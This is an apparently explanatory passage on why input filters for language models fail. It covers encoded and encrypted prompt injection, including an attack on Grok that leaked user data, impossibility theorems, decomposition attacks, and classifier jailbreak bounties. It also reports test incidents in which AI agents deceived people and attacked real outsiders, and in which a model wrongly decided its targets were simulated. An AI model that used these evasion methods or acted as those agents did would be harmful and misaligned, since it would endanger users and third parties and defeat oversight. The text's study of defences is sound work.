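Language models can read many encodings that nobody deliberately taught them. The web pages and program code used in training contain a lot of Base64, a standard way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, and many simple ciphers, which swap each letter for another. A detector's training data may include few or no attacks in these forms, so a low score for an encoded passage is weak evidence that its content is harmless.

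Rare languages can cause the same problem even when the writer is not trying to hide anything. A large model may understand Welsh fairly well because its training data cover much of the public web, while a small detector may have learned from attacks written almost entirely in English. The detector's scores would be unreliable for Welsh text, whether it came from an honest supplier or an attacker.

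Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters, such as marks that control the direction of text, and different letters that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A filter that matches known phrases compares the numbers, so one unusual character can prevent a match, although the model may still work out the word. Invisible characters can also carry text that a model reads but a screen doesn't show, so the worker wouldn't notice it if she checked the email herself.

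The detector and the model may split the same characters into different tokens. Some small classifiers convert all text to lower case, or replace every character outside their vocabulary with the same placeholder, so two different messages can become identical before the classifier scores them. How text is split also affects the main model, as the retokenising tests on Vicuna showed.

Images are the simplest case, because a detector that only accepts text can't read them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which measures how many refusals a guardrail causes, tested two such detectors. The test software removed the image before calling the detector, so neither detector ever blocked anything because of an image. A company can first extract the text from an image for the detector, but the extraction software and the model may read faint or distorted lettering differently.

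### Why a cheaper filter understands less

A filter has to check every input, and nearly all of them are harmless, so companies want it to be fast and cheap. That means it has to be smaller and quicker than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues saw that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

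A small detector has fewer parameters than the model, and usually less varied training data. It also tends to classify the input in one pass, whereas a model can work through a difficult passage over hundreds of tokens, and an agent can write and run a program to decode it. A filter that needs a minute to decode a message can't do so if the company allows it only a tenth of a second.

If the company gives the office assistant a stronger model but keeps the same filter, the gap can grow, because the new model can probably decode messages that the old one couldn't. Testing the filter with the old model would not reveal this.

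### Encrypted instructions and Grok

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, that used encrypted instructions on a web page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that when a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to the attacker. The user received no warning. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), a Russian account of the same research, lists the data as the current conversation and the user's name, approximate location and subscription level.

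The researchers made 20 attempts on the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast, and about 40% succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 20% and 65%. Most of the attempts that failed did so because Grok made decryption mistakes, rather than because a filter detected the attack, so a model that decrypted more reliably would probably have leaked data more often.

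Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but said nothing about a fix, and it did not answer two more messages in August. The attack still worked when SC Media covered it on 20 August, and Xakep wrote that there was no fix by the end of the month. Both accounts rely on Adversa's own tests, and neither describes an attack on real users.

The filters missed the instructions because they checked the encrypted text without decrypting it, and it looked like harmless data. After Grok decrypted it, the readable instructions entered the context as a result from Grok's own tool, and no filter checked them. A detector placed where the software assembles the context would have received the readable instructions. Such a detector would not help if a model decoded a message in its own reasoning, because the readable text would never pass through an input channel.

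Adversa had earlier used a similar technique to get forbidden content and the system prompt out of Google's Gemini. By August, the technique worked noticeably less well. The researchers didn't know whether Google had improved its filters, changed the model, or both.

### Normalising and decoding before the check

The fastest countermeasure is to normalise the characters. Ordinary code removes invisible characters and converts variants of a letter to a standard form before the text reaches the detector. This adds almost no delay and undoes many tricks that rely on unusual characters, but it doesn't help with a cipher, a rare language or an image.

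It can also damage legitimate text. One common form of Unicode normalisation turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" becomes "102". Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so removing them can spoil the spelling. Standard normalisation leaves the Cyrillic "a" unchanged because Cyrillic is a real alphabet. A company that converted Cyrillic letters to their Latin lookalikes would garble the names of its Ukrainian customers.

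The model should receive the same normalised text as the detector. If the detector checks a normalised copy but the software passes the original to the model, the two again read different messages. Likewise, if the software shrinks an image before the model reads it, the filter should check the smaller version.

Before the check, the software can also look for passages in known encodings such as Base64, decode them, and give the detector both the decoded text and the original. Compressed documents need this step anyway, because they are unreadable until unpacked. For rare languages, the filter can translate the text first, but this requires an extra model call, and the translation may contain mistakes.

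But an attacker can put one encoding inside another. Ten known encodings in up to three layers give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible sequences. A filter can often recognise the right one and skip the rest, but it needs a limit on layers and time, and it doesn't check anything beyond that limit. The developer also has to know the encodings in advance, while an attacker can invent a new one and explain it to the model in ordinary words. The filter would need much of the model's ability in order to follow the explanation.

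### Rejecting what the filter cannot read

A company could instead block any passage that its filter can't decode. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted, and it covers encodings nobody has thought of yet. It would have stopped the encrypted page from reaching Grok if the filter had recognised the page's encrypted data as unreadable.

But legitimate mail also contains many unreadable strings. Digital signatures, tracking numbers and the long codes in password-reset links all look random. If the filter kept every such email from the office assistant, the worker would miss deliveries and invoices. The filter could make exceptions for known formats, or for strings shorter than some limit, but then an attacker could try to write an encoded message that qualifies for an exception.

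*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles whose question is hidden in a story, shows how much harmless material a strict filter can block. The model provider's content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through, so the low number of answers doesn't show that it couldn't solve them. No filter blocked any attempts with several other models, including GPT-6 Astra. Presentation seems to matter too, since Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal notation but accepted some in prose. These results don't establish what triggered the filter, so they illustrate a possible drawback but don't test this particular rule.

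Rejecting unreadable text also requires the filter to recognise it. A message can look ordinary but carry a second meaning that only the model extracts. The filter would then read every word and still miss the instruction.

### A filter as capable as the model

If the filter were a copy of the main model, it could read roughly what the model reads, including rare languages and text in images, but it would roughly double the compute needed to process each input. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes that separate guard models require their own pass over the text.

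A copy of the model used as a filter would also need the same tools and as much time to reason, since Grok decrypted the instructions by running code. The filter would then run programs on hostile input, so the company would need to isolate it carefully. The copy would read the attacker's instructions in plain text, so Willison's objection to model-based detectors also applies to it.

An alternative that takes less computation is to reuse what the main model has already computed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* argues that guards outside the model miss a lot of evidence in its internal states. AEGIS, the detector described earlier, uses this evidence. Such a detector needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually don't have. It also works while the model is reading, so it isn't strictly an input filter.

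### A theorem about cheap filters

These countermeasures leave open whether a better-designed filter that uses little compute could succeed. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter exists. They presented the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2026.

They consider a company that doesn't trust its model. The company can test prompts on the model while training a filter, but the finished filter must decide on each prompt much faster than the model answers it. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts.

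Let G be a program that generates innocent prompts, and M any language model that takes about *t* steps to produce a token. Theorem 1 states that there is a second program G′, about as fast as G, and a modified model M′ with three properties. For each harmful prompt *m* on a given list,

1. if *z* is a prompt that G′ generates from *m*, then M′(*z*) has almost the same distribution of answers as M(*m*),
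2. if *z* comes from G, then M′(*z*) and M(*z*) are almost always the same,
3. for every filter F that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps,

|Pr[F blocks a prompt from G′] − Pr[F blocks a prompt from G]| ≤ λ^(−c).

Here ε is a constant between 0 and 1, *c* is a positive constant, and λ is a security parameter, which sets the size of the numbers in the construction. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as λ grows, so a filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts can block only slightly more than 1% of harmful ones, which is hardly better than blocking at random.

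The second property makes M′ hard to detect in testing. M′ behaves like the original model on ordinary prompts, so a company that samples such prompts will almost never find anything wrong.

### Time-lock puzzles

Theorem 1 depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". The maker can produce a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long series of steps to solve it. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) explains that the solver can't speed this up by dividing the work among many computers.

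The original puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, publishes *n* and a starting number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. With the primes 11 and 23, *n* is 253. If *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 253 each time:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

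The answer is 71. Every squaring needs the result of the previous one, so ten people working together would be no faster than one.

The maker knows the primes and can therefore use a shortcut based on a theorem by Euler, replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (11 − 1)(23 − 1) = 220. The exponent is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, the maker needs only 2^128 and 2^16, whose remainders after division by 253 are 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which again leaves 71.

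This shortcut saves little work with ten squarings but a great deal with a million. The solver must do a million squarings in a row, while the maker can reduce the exponent to 56 and reach the answer, 163, in a few dozen multiplications. In practice *n* has hundreds of digits, because anyone can factor a number as small as 253 and use the same shortcut.

Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to do repeated squaring without knowing the primes. The evidence is that nobody has found one in decades of cryptographic use. A time-lock puzzle seems to need some mathematical structure. *On the (Im)possibility of Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Afshar, Chung and colleagues) cites an earlier proof that if a puzzle's difficulty rests only on an idealised random function, a solver can break it in about as many rounds as its maker needed steps to create it.

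A large quantum computer could factor *n* and so break the original puzzle. Newer puzzles are based on a problem that researchers hope quantum computers can't solve. But Ball and colleagues proved Theorem 1 only for repeated squaring and left open whether it extends to other puzzles.

### Why the harmful prompts look innocent

A text generator such as G chooses its words partly at random. G′ makes those choices using an encrypted message and the puzzle that unlocks it. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt from G. The modified model M′ reconstructs the choices, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden message. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the message.

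None of the countermeasures above would detect this difference in reading, because the input has no strange characters to normalise and no unreadable passage to decode or reject. To find the message, a filter would need about as much computing time as the model has.

### Filters with as much time as the model

Theorems 2 and 3 show that even this may not be enough if the model is working with the attacker. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, including filters slower than the model. They also need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles.

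In Theorem 2, the attacker and the model share a secret key. Suppose the message is 1011 and the key is 0110. Adding them digit by digit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives 1101. The model can recover the message by adding the key again, but without the key all 16 possible four-digit messages fit 1101 equally well. A key used this way can hide only one message of its own length. To hide many messages with a short key, Ball and colleagues assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

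Theorem 3 uses public-key encryption instead. The model has a private key, and the matching public key is available to everyone, including the filter. Any attacker can then hide a message that only the model can read, without arranging anything in advance with the model's developer. However, someone has to build the private key into the model.

Collusion might seem far-fetched when a company buys a model from a well-known developer, but it is more plausible for a model of uncertain origin, since whoever trained it could have added such a key. Filtering cannot rule this out, so the company would need to inspect the model's parameters or know how the developer trained it.

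### Filters that edit the prompt

The first three theorems concern detectors. Theorem 5 uses watermarking to show that a rewriter can fail too, even though changing the words could destroy the hidden message without anyone having to find it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that someone with a secret key can detect, but that looks like ordinary variation to everyone else. Developers want to use watermarks to identify text written by their models, so they try to make the pattern survive editing.

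Let E be a class of permitted edits, such as changes that preserve the meaning of a prompt. Suppose a watermark is undetectable to the filter and survives every edit in E. An attacker can then send ordinary-looking prompts that carry the watermark to a model that produces a harmful output whenever it detects the watermark. A filter limited to edits in E can't remove the watermark. It also can't tell these prompts from innocent ones, so it can't reject them without rejecting innocent prompts too.

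The formal version of Theorem 5 requires the attacker and the model to share the key, though the informal statement doesn't mention this collusion. The theorem also depends on a watermark that may not exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that fully provable watermarking is beyond the current state of the art. The wider the class E of edits, the harder it is to find a watermark that survives all of them. Their definition also allows edits to be applied in sequence, so if E includes small changes of meaning, enough of them might turn any text into any other, and no watermark could survive that.

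The theorem therefore suggests that light editing may not be enough for real rewriters, but it leaves open what a thorough paraphrase can achieve. A filter can always avoid the theorem's limits by making edits outside E, such as deleting most of the prompt, but it would then lose what the user wanted.

Ball and colleagues also construct a model and a standard of harm, and prove that no efficient filter can recognise which of the model's outputs are harmful by that standard (Theorem 4). They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters only where harm is hard to judge.

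### How far the theorems reach

The theorem is narrower than Quanta Magazine's presentation of it as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology. For every model M, there is some modified model M′ that a filter using little compute can't protect, and M′ contains machinery built to find the hidden messages. In the formal version, M′ also has a list of harmful prompts and ignores any hidden message that isn't on it. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of such models contrived, but they argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, and they cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that stole over 60 million dollars. That history is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that any commercial model behaves like M′.

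The difference matters in practice because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has deliberately built this machinery into an ordinary model. An attacker has to tell the model that there is something to decode, and a filter can look for that. An ordinary model also does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it would need a long stretch of reasoning or a tool that runs code to perform a million squarings. But researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere later used much simpler encodings to get prompts past the filters of several production systems.

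Requiring a weaker filter is realistic, but the theorem needs a large gap. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) put the model's running time at *t* and the filter's at *t*^ε, and describe the filter as "substantially cheaper than the model it guards". If *t* were 10^12 and ε were ½, the filter would get 10^6 steps, a millionth of the model's. The theorem gives no value for ε and describes what happens as the numbers grow, so it doesn't show whether a guard model a tenth the size of the main model would fail.

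Ball and colleagues apply their result to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for more dangerous systems. Bengio and his co-authors accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that a company with a trustworthy system of equal ability would have little reason to use the untrusted one. This reply is strong if the worry is the model itself, but weaker for the office assistant, where the company may trust the model and not the emails. A second copy of the model with no tools and no access to files could still be worth running, because an attacker would have to mislead both.

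Experiments on real systems give only weak support for the predicted limit. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, put simple filters around a range of models and let the filters make more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. But these filters mostly chose among the model's answers instead of inspecting its input. Dutt and colleagues also judged harm by keywords, which can appear in refusals and other harmless answers, so the measured rate could stay above zero even if the real rate fell to zero.

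The theorems are more useful for showing what a guarantee would need. A vendor can't prove a filter safe for every model by testing prompts and answers alone, because M′ would pass those tests. A guarantee for one model would need evidence of how that model works internally, or a restriction on the input that leaves no room for a hidden message. Theorem 1 assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to contain a puzzle. The supplier's delivery date, restricted to one of 30 working days, carries less than five bits, far too little to contain a puzzle.

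## Policies that inspecting the input cannot settle

A filter that checks every channel and reads each message exactly as the model does may still be unable to determine whether the system will break the policy. Sometimes the input lacks the necessary information, such as which file the model will open. In other cases the input contains all the necessary information, but no algorithm can always work out the answer from it. How much either problem matters depends on what the policy forbids.

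### Rules about form and rules about effect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. Suppose the office assistant's company calls its planned merger "Kestrel" and bans any email containing that word from the assistant's context. This rule is syntactic, and ordinary code can check it without error by searching every email for the word. An email that calls the merger "the bird project" gets through, but it doesn't break the rule as written.

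If the rule instead concerns what the assistant writes, an input filter has to predict the answer, while a check on the finished answer can still search for "Kestrel". If the worker asks for six bird names for the new meeting rooms, one of them might be Kestrel, and nothing in her request shows whether it will be. A language model also gives every token at least a tiny probability. Unless the software discards the least likely tokens, any prompt could lead to the forbidden word, and only a filter that blocked every prompt would enforce the rule. A company could sensibly ignore a chance of one in a billion, but its filter would then only reduce the risk of breaking the rule.

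The company's real aim is to keep anyone outside from learning of the merger. That is a rule about the effect of what is written, and no list of words captures it. The sentence "Maria is in Oslo on Thursday" could reveal the merger to a journalist who knows the other company has its head office there, but mean nothing to anyone else.

### Rice's theorem

Mathematicians have known since 1953 that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. This result, called Rice's theorem, applies to what a program does rather than how its code is written.

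No checker can read any script and always correctly predict whether it will ever send a file outside the company. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P that sends nothing itself ever finishes. We would write a script that runs P and then sends a file outside the company. The script would send the file exactly when P finishes, so predicting whether it sends the file would also predict whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

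Running the script can show that it sends a file, but cannot show that it never will, because a script that has run for a week without sending one might still do so tomorrow.

Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to language models that read and write programs. If a company permits or forbids programs according to what they do, no filter can classify all of them correctly, whether they appear in the model's input or its output. For example, the worker might receive a spreadsheet containing a macro (a small program) and ask the assistant to run it. A filter that reads the macro cannot always determine whether it will leak something. Glukhov and colleagues also argue that when a prompt gives the model a procedure to follow, only running the model reveals the outcome. This extension is less certain than the theorem, because an English sentence doesn't have the fixed meaning that a line of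 code has.

Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and accept inputs of limited length. If the company stops every macro after one minute, a filter could in principle run each macro for a minute on an isolated machine and observe what it does. But the macro might fetch instructions from an outside server, or act only on the last day of the month. The test would then have to reproduce the server's future replies or the date on which the macro will run, and neither is in the macro's code. Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too.

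But many programs are easy to judge. A macro that adds up a column and contains no command for opening a file or a network connection is safe to run, and a filter can verify this from the code. The company could accept only macros of this kind, but it would then reject some harmless ones that do more.

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues holds for texts of limited length but concerns only outputs. They assume that a user can have the model transform its answer reversibly, and that a forbidden answer stays forbidden after the transformation if the user can undo it. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a transformed forbidden one, so a check that reads only the answer would have to permit everything or nothing. They state that this doesn't prove the same for input filters. The all-or-nothing result also fails for a check that reads the user's request together with the answer.

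### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November 2026 preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long, gives a more general account of which policies a perfect check could enforce. It defines a guard as a program that reads a prompt and the model's finished output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and no others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every possible output, whether the policy forbids it.

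The main theorem shows that if a model can produce every finite string of characters, a guard can enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and any guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

One direction of the proof is immediate, since an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard gives an algorithm that decides the policy. Given any string *w*, the algorithm tries one prompt after another, with every possible sequence of random choices, until the model produces *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. The guard's verdict on *w* then shows whether the policy forbids it.

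The infinite number of errors follows from the same idea. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could list and correct them all to produce an exact guard.

The table applies the theorem to several policies.

| Policy on outputs | Can an algorithm decide every case? |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by searching for the phrases |
| No false statement of arithmetic with addition and multiplication | No, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
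| No program that ever performs a certain action | No, by a version of Rice's theorem |
| No program that performs the action within a fixed number of steps | Yes, by running it for that many steps |
| No message that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to perform the action | No, because the message could describe any program |

The last row describes an idealised reader who carries out every instruction exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that neither a person nor an agent that reads documents fits this description, so the result proves nothing about persuasion or prompt injection.

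The theorem gives no error rate either, because it doesn't take into account how often the model produces each output. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any small number δ, a finite set of outputs accounts for more than a share 1 − δ of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this set blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than a share δ of what the model produces. With δ at 0.1%, that would be fewer than one output in a thousand. But for an undecidable policy, no general method can construct such guards.

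Every commercial model also has a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, such as a list of the forbidden outputs. But a model with 100,000 different tokens can produce 10^1000 answers of 200 tokens, far too many for anyone to list. Knowing that an exact guard exists is therefore of little practical use unless someone can find one that is small and fast. Amer and colleagues leave open how much computation such a guard would need, and the theorem by Ball and colleagues on filters that use little computation is relevant to that question.

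Amer and colleagues' guard can read the finished output, which an input filter cannot do, so extending the result to input filters requires a further argument. That argument works for an idealised assistant that runs any script it receives exactly as written, for as long as the script takes. A perfect input filter for this assistant would have to predict what every script does, which Rice's theorem rules out.

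A real assistant refuses some scripts, makes mistakes with others and stops after a time limit. In principle, a filter could predict the assistant's behaviour by running a copy of the whole system through every possible sequence of random choices. This would take far more computation than running the assistant, and the copy would need the same mailbox, files and replies from outside services. For products in use today, the computation required and the missing information are therefore more immediate obstacles than undecidability.

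Restricting the input can remove these obstacles. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the company approves a fixed set of prompts and answers in advance and the model becomes little more than a lookup table. The company could then check every combination, although there might be too many to check in practice. Users would also lose most of what makes a language model useful.

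### Harmless requests that add up

Suppose the company keeps secret the price it pays its supplier for each part. Someone asks the assistant how much the company spent with this supplier last year, and the answer is €1,200,000. In another conversation, the same person asks how many parts arrived, and the answer is 40,000. Neither figure is secret, but dividing the first by the second gives the price, €30.

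Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. Each request and each answer is permissible, and the user assembles the forbidden result outside the system. When a filter judges one input at a time, nothing in either question would justify blocking it, and blocking both would inconvenience the accountants and warehouse staff who ask them every week. Better classification doesn't help, because no single request violates the policy. Amer and colleagues leave such combinations out of their analysis, so even a guard that is exact by their definition could let them through.

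The method works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Any forbidden text consists of letters, but a model that supplies letters on request reveals nothing, because only someone who already knew the text could put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the danger has to be judged case by case.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to such questions. They represented each of 600 harmful goals by five neutral questions and asked eight models each question separately. The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, but its combined answers were still competitive in usefulness with those of the other models. Within two model families, larger models tended to give more useful answers. Language models judged the usefulness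 of the answers without expert review, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how much real harm the combined answers could do.

Attackers have used this approach in practice. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

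### Monitoring conversations and accounts

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes a monitor that follows the whole conversation, because checks on only the latest prompt miss an intention that emerges over many turns. Such a monitor would catch the question about the number of parts if it came soon after the question about spending, but not if the user started a new conversation in between.

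Liao and colleagues built a defence that searches a store of past questions for any that might serve the same purpose as a new question, then shows the new question and the retrieved ones to a guard model. They trained the search model to match questions by purpose, since two parts of one plan may have no words or topic in common. With one retrieved question, the guard models recognised between 39% and 54% of the harmful goals, depending on the guard. Retrieving five raised this to between 58.5% and 76.5%, but even the best combination missed almost a quarter of the goals.

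When the guards were given five retrieved questions, between 5% and 14% of the questions they flagged were false alarms that belonged to harmless goals. That share would be far higher in real traffic, where harmful goals are much rarer. The search also sometimes retrieves unrelated questions, which a guard could combine into an apparent plot. Among 50,000 real user questions, the top result belonged to the right goal 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 77.2% when Liao and colleagues added similar-looking questions with other purposes.

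An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts. Brown and colleagues found that a standard monitor, which checks one agent session at a time, caught such attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds. They built a monitor that groups related sessions from different accounts and occasionally has a language model examine a group. It caught the attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors and added almost no delay for roughly 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for a service with millions of users. The traffic was also simulated, although testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months.

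*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on all monitors of this type. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a forbidden result. They might belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests, the timing and all other data available to the service are identical in both cases, any monitor has to treat them identically, so it must either let the attacker through or block the strangers.

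How much this matters depends on what harmless users do. Sun and colleagues show that a monitor can stop an attack while blocking few legitimate requests if harmless users return to accounts with a recognisable history and the attacker gets only one attempt. The monitor loses this advantage once the attacker can try again and learn from what the service blocks.

One study tested defences against attacks that request a task in separate pieces. It used 91 tasks that models refuse when someone requests them directly. A defence was acceptable if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. No acceptable defence reliably stopped the attacks. When the type of task was new to the defences, the attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time against every acceptable defence. One monitor received perfect information about what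 each request contributed to a task and pooled it across all users. It could stop every attack, but only by blocking more than 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces.

These results come from constructed traffic and artificial cybersecurity tasks, so they don't show how often such attacks occur or succeed against real services. Sun and colleagues note that a service can overcome the limit by using evidence from outside the requests, such as verified identities, or by making new accounts expensive. The office assistant has an advantage over a public chatbot because the company knows which employee is using each account, but two employees could still each ask an innocent question and compare the answers.

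Memory also affects everyone else, because the service has to keep and search its users' past conversations. Liao and colleagues recognise this as a problem for privacy and consent. An employee might reasonably object to a system that searches months of her questions for signs of a plot.

### Violations with no malicious input

All of these attacks require someone who wants the system to break the policy, but a system can also break it when nobody wants it to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, the agents were meant to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. UK AISI carried out 122 runs across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions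 in 10 of the runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A project maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents deceived people and attacked outsiders, though nobody had told them to. UK AISI concluded that they did so to complete the task. The test conditions made this more likely. The agents had open internet access and no instruction to leave real people alone, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. An error in some prompts also made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits, but agents misbehaved in some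 runs without that error.

A filter that rejected every hacking task would have prevented the incident, but also the test. It would have been harder for a filter to let the challenge through and still guarantee that the agent stayed inside the simulated network. Most runs went as intended, which suggests that the task alone didn't determine the outcome. But the runs used different models and two different networks, so the comparison isn't clean.

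UK AISI's researchers later recreated the test with simulated targets. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. A filter that asked a copy of the model whether an attack would harm real people could therefore still mispredict what the agent would do.

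Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three related incidents, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, Mythos 5 convinced itself that the target was simulated, and a newer research model stopped. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a very low rate, although a model could gain such access only in runs with a working connection.

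UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests. But an ordinary office task can also leave an agent to choose its own methods. Suppose the worker writes, "Get the supplier to agree to Thursday." The assistant might offer a later payment date, or it might send the supplier the company's confidential sales forecast to show how urgent the order is. The same legitimate request could lead to either action, and the supplier may have sent only a polite refusal.

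## How much filters reduce attacks in deployed products

A filter that doesn't fully enforce a policy can still be worth using. If it stops all but a handful of 100,000 attempts to get help with a chemical weapon, most people would want it. The best evidence that filters can do this comes from Anthropic, which has trained classifiers to block questions about a few kinds of weapon and paid outsiders to try to get past them.

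### Classifiers trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. They argue that a beginner would need one to make a weapon, because the work has many steps and a beginner can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

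The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and producing restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medicines and school chemistry. A language model then writes example questions and answers for each category, and software adds translations, paraphrases and versions that use known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

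Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The most successful participant got six questions answered across all reports combined when answers had to be similar in detail to the unrestricted model's.

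The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. An improved version focused on chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation. In automated tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. Those attacks included some new techniques and some designed to get past classifiers, but nobody adjusted them in response to this version's refusals.

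### The input classifier's share

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. On this sample, the input classifier stopped six out of seven attacks that got past the model's training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

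The starting rate of 16% is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, and the answers were probably no longer very harmful. The comparison also doesn't show how many attacks the output classifier would have stopped on its own. The participants wrote their prompts to beat both classifiers, so the 2% doesn't measure how well the input classifier would do against prompts written to beat only that classifier.

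The two classifiers also depend on each other. The output classifier can't detect an encoded answer without the prompt that set up the encoding, so the developers trained the input classifier to block such prompts. The output classifier can also cut off an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 answers, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in 1.17% of attempts.

### The 2026 successor

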